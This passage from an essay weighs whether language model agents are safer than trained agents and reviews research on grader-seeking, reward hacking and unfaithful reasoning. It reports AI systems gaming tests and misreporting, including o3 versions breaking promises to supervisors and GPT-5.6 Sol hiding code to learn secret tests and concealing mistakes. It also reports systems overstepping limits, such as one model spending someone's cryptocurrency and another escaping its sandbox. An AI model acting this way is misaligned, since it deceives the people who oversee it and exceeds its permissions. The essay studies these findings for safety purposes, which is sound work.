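A related argument from 2023 is that developers should use fine-tuning to make a model's individual answers helpful and true, and leave the pursuit of larger outcomes to a scaffold. The scaffold holds the goal and the plan in plain English, where people can read and change them. Fine-tuning trains the model further and keeps whatever does best at a task, which can select for agency without showing anyone what the agent's goals are. On this view, mixing the two is risky because an agent that got its main goals from training might have an incentive to misrepresent its thoughts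 in the text that people read.

Developers have since combined language agents with reinforcement learning by training models on the results of whole tasks and then running them in scaffolds. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had described how this might happen. If language agents performed worse than agents trained by reinforcement learning, they noted, money would go to the latter.

### Stating a goal and getting it followed

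In *Steering systems*, Max H objects that if a good goal is easy to specify, so is a bad one, and the bad one may even be simpler. "Order as many pumps as possible" takes six words, while a full description of what the owner wants would include a budget, a dry kitchen floor and much else that nobody would think to list. Max H's own, more extreme example is that a function that gives high scores to worlds made of tiny molecular squiggles is probably simpler than one that captures human values.

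Language models have weakened this objection. A current model can infer, without being told, that someone with one dishwasher doesn't want ninety pumps. That doesn't help when the person giving the instructions wants to do harm. Herd now expects developers to make following instructions the central goal, and acknowledges that this would allow selfish people to seize control.

A model can also understand a goal and do something else. The OpenAI model that paid with someone else's cryptocurrency had considered whether it had permission, so it didn't fail for lack of common sense. The program in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's Lego example, by contrast, had no concept of stacking. With recent models, the harder problem is what they learned in training to aim for when the instructions conflict with the reward.

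### Models that side with their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to aim for the approval of its grader, the automated process that scores its work. This is hard to observe because a model that aims to please the grader behaves just like one that aims to please the developers, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

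The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the model believed. They generated thousands of fake memos, news articles and blog posts set in a world where the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer the opposite, then trained a copy of the model on them. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate.

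One of the styles was the list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, as opposed to a loop. If R is the share of answers that use comprehensions, the measure is

R(grader wants comprehensions, users want loops) − R(grader wants loops, users want comprehensions)

A positive number means that the model sides with the grader. Giving the two parties opposite preferences is essential. In early trials with only one party, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing, so a model that wrote what the grader liked might have been trying to please the users. (For the main results, Højmark and colleagues used the difference in log-odds, which still registers changes when a share is close to 0% or 100%.)

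The researchers first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the party each model was trained to please, though the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, whether the other party was the users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on two of the four main tests and smaller and less certain on the other two. When the documents set two of the other parties against each other, the results changed comparatively little during training.

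Højmark and colleagues also used the method on honesty. To finish a coding task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then break that promise. If it kept the promise, it failed the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise. In each column, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as wanting the opposite of what the grader rewarded.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
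|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned from any of the documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour, making it keep its promise more often than the early version did. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed a similar pattern.

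This single belief had a large effect on what the model did, which could be seen as supporting Herd. But the belief is a poor substitute for a goal that people can write down. It concerns what earns a high score, so it gives little guidance when the model thinks nobody is scoring it, or when the grader can't tell good work from bad. Safety training may not fix this because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, it might only teach the model what gets rewarded in particular settings, without changing its underlying preferences.

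The o3 versions had no safety training, so their results don't show how the released o3 behaves. But gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released, also sided with the grader, by an average of 33 percentage points when the style was list comprehensions. In a copy that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the average was 86 points. The same kind of training raised the average only from 2 to 15 points in another model, Kimi K2.5, so the effect varies a lot between models.

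The results are still a serious problem for the assumption behind Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's numbers. In one transcript, which Højmark and colleagues say they chose because it was striking, a user asked a late version of o3 for an odd number. Data attached to the request showed that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model explicitly disregarded the request even though the user's goal was very clear.

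In 2023, Christiano thought agents might become as useful as people "before we start seeing any serious form of reward hacking", which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. That was too optimistic for the agents companies went on to build. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out about a task's secret tests. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same kind of loop. But Christiano was describing agents whose abilities came mainly from readable steps, and GPT-5.6 Sol isn't one. Its behaviour supports his view that heavy training on results is the more dangerous approach.

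### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

An agent that reasons in English is easier to oversee only if its reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects what determines the agent's actions. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that a hint in the prompt, such as the user's guess, could lead GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model to argue for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that nobody would give an agent such a biased prompt, and that GPT-4 didn't make the same mistakes when they tried it. The first reply doesn't account for everything agents read. An agent shopping for a pump, for example, reads many pages written by people who want to influence its choice.

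The second reply has some later support. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than ordinary language models, though that study used only one kind of hint, on multiple-choice questions. It also describes evidence that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of the reasoning. A good result on multiple-choice questions therefore doesn't show that an agent's notes about a purchase are faithful.

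*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) looked for signs of unfaithful reasoning. The less certain a model was of its final answer, the less faithful the step from its reasoning to that answer tended to be. The rank correlation between certainty and faithfulness ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and question sets, where 1 would mean that the two always rose together. Faithfulness was not consistently related to whether the answer was right. Users therefore can't take a correct answer as a sign of faithful reasoning, and the final step tends to be less faithful when the model is unsure, which is when an owner would most want to check it.

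Someone reading only the o3 versions' reasoning might miss some of their interest in the grader. On tests designed to reveal that interest, their reasoning mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but they took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned one. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward.

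Christiano predicted part of this in 2023, when he wrote that reasoning would become less faithful for questions of any fixed difficulty because models would learn to answer them without the text. By the same logic, written reasoning should stay most useful for tasks that a model can't yet do without it. An agent planning to defraud a supplier over several weeks would probably leave traces in its notes, but it might decide to break a single promise without leaving any.

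### Goals that change after release

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also considered whether the language model inside an agent might develop its own goals and insert them into the plans it writes. They thought this unlikely because the model would have no information showing that its output was driving an agent, and because its weights wouldn't change while the agent ran. It could pursue a long plan only by storing notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

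The first of these conditions no longer holds. A coding agent's prompt now lists the tools it can use, and developers train models inside the same kind of loop. This makes it harder to dismiss Max H's objection that a capable enough world modeler or planner might contain an agent with different aims. The notes GPT-5.6 Sol left itself about concealing mistakes show that a model can use its memory this way. OpenAI could read those notes, which supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's last point.

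The second condition may not last. Even in the 2023 post, Herd wondered whether a system's values would shift as it continued to learn. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, warn that even an agent given well-specified goals may gradually drift from them when it works for a long time without supervision. A coding agent told to change only certain files might slowly begin to edit others.

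Learning that updates the weights could have a deeper effect. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a model's safety training is in the same weights as its other abilities, so later learning could overwrite it. No separate part holds the goals, which is the reverse of what Herd hoped for in 2023.

Herd has developed this worry in more recent work. *Seven sources of goals in LLM agents* lists, among other sources, hostile instructions hidden in material the agent reads and changes in how the agent interprets its goals. An agent with the goal of protecting people might come to believe that "person" includes AI agents like itself, and so act differently even though the wording of its goal hadn't changed. In September 2025, *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* added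 that an agent's conclusions about its own goals are very hard to predict, because long chains of thought can take it far from anything in its training. The agent needs only enough memory to retain those conclusions.

In 2026 Herd and six other researchers wrote a series of posts, *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, about models that keep learning after release. One of them, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, compares such a model to an employee shaped by the job. People whose employers reward billable hours can become less honest about how they spend their time, and an agent that learns from sales targets might become manipulative in the same way. The post also predicts that agents will think about their goals when those goals conflict. An agent that can't be both helpful and honest in a given case might decide that one always comes first, save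 that conclusion, and pass it to other copies through shared memory.

Herd and the other researchers consider learning much more dangerous when it changes the weights than when it adds to a text file. People can search a text file for worrying conclusions and delete them. But an agent can also easily copy a text file, and so pass its goals to new agents without stealing any weights.

Herd still thinks language model agents are a better prospect than other routes to AGI, mainly because they reason in English, but is less confident than in 2023. Herd expects people can probably align such agents until they are about as capable and independent as a human, "but then it gets really dicey", and puts humanity's chances of long-term survival at around 50%. Herd's plan now combines several methods, including training agents to notice and reject goals they shouldn't have, and no longer depends on aligning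 one part.

### What a prompt still controls

Some of this advantage remains. Most agents still get their tasks from a prompt and usually follow it. If the dishwasher's owner changes the price limit from $80 to $60, a current agent will very probably look for a cheaper pump. People can correct ordinary mistakes this way within seconds, which they can't do with a goal that exists only in a network's weights. But what the model learned in training can now conflict with the prompt, and the agent is least reliable at following an instruction when breaking it would have earned a higher score during training.

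Ordinary software can provide some of what Herd wanted from a steering part. If the payment tool refuses any charge above $80, the limit holds even when the model would ignore it, so the owner needn't rely on a written instruction alone. This doesn't align the model, which may keep trying to exceed the limit, and the OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox shows that a capable agent can sometimes get past such barriers.

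Developers could also train agents in a way that preserves more of the benefit. In the comments on his own 2023 post about the capabilities of language model agents, Christiano suggested rewarding each action according to an overseer's judgement of it, whatever its results. The overseer would approve of asking the maker's support desk for a part number whether or not the right pump arrived. An agent trained this way would have less to gain from a trick that worked, provided the overseer recognised and rejected it. Christiano thought this would be about as safe as having a model imitate people and more likely to keep up with competitors, though perhaps still not enough. DeepSeek's trouble with scoring individual steps suggests that he was right to doubt that it would keep up. The company made its large gains by rewarding final answers, and other developers have the same incentive to do so.
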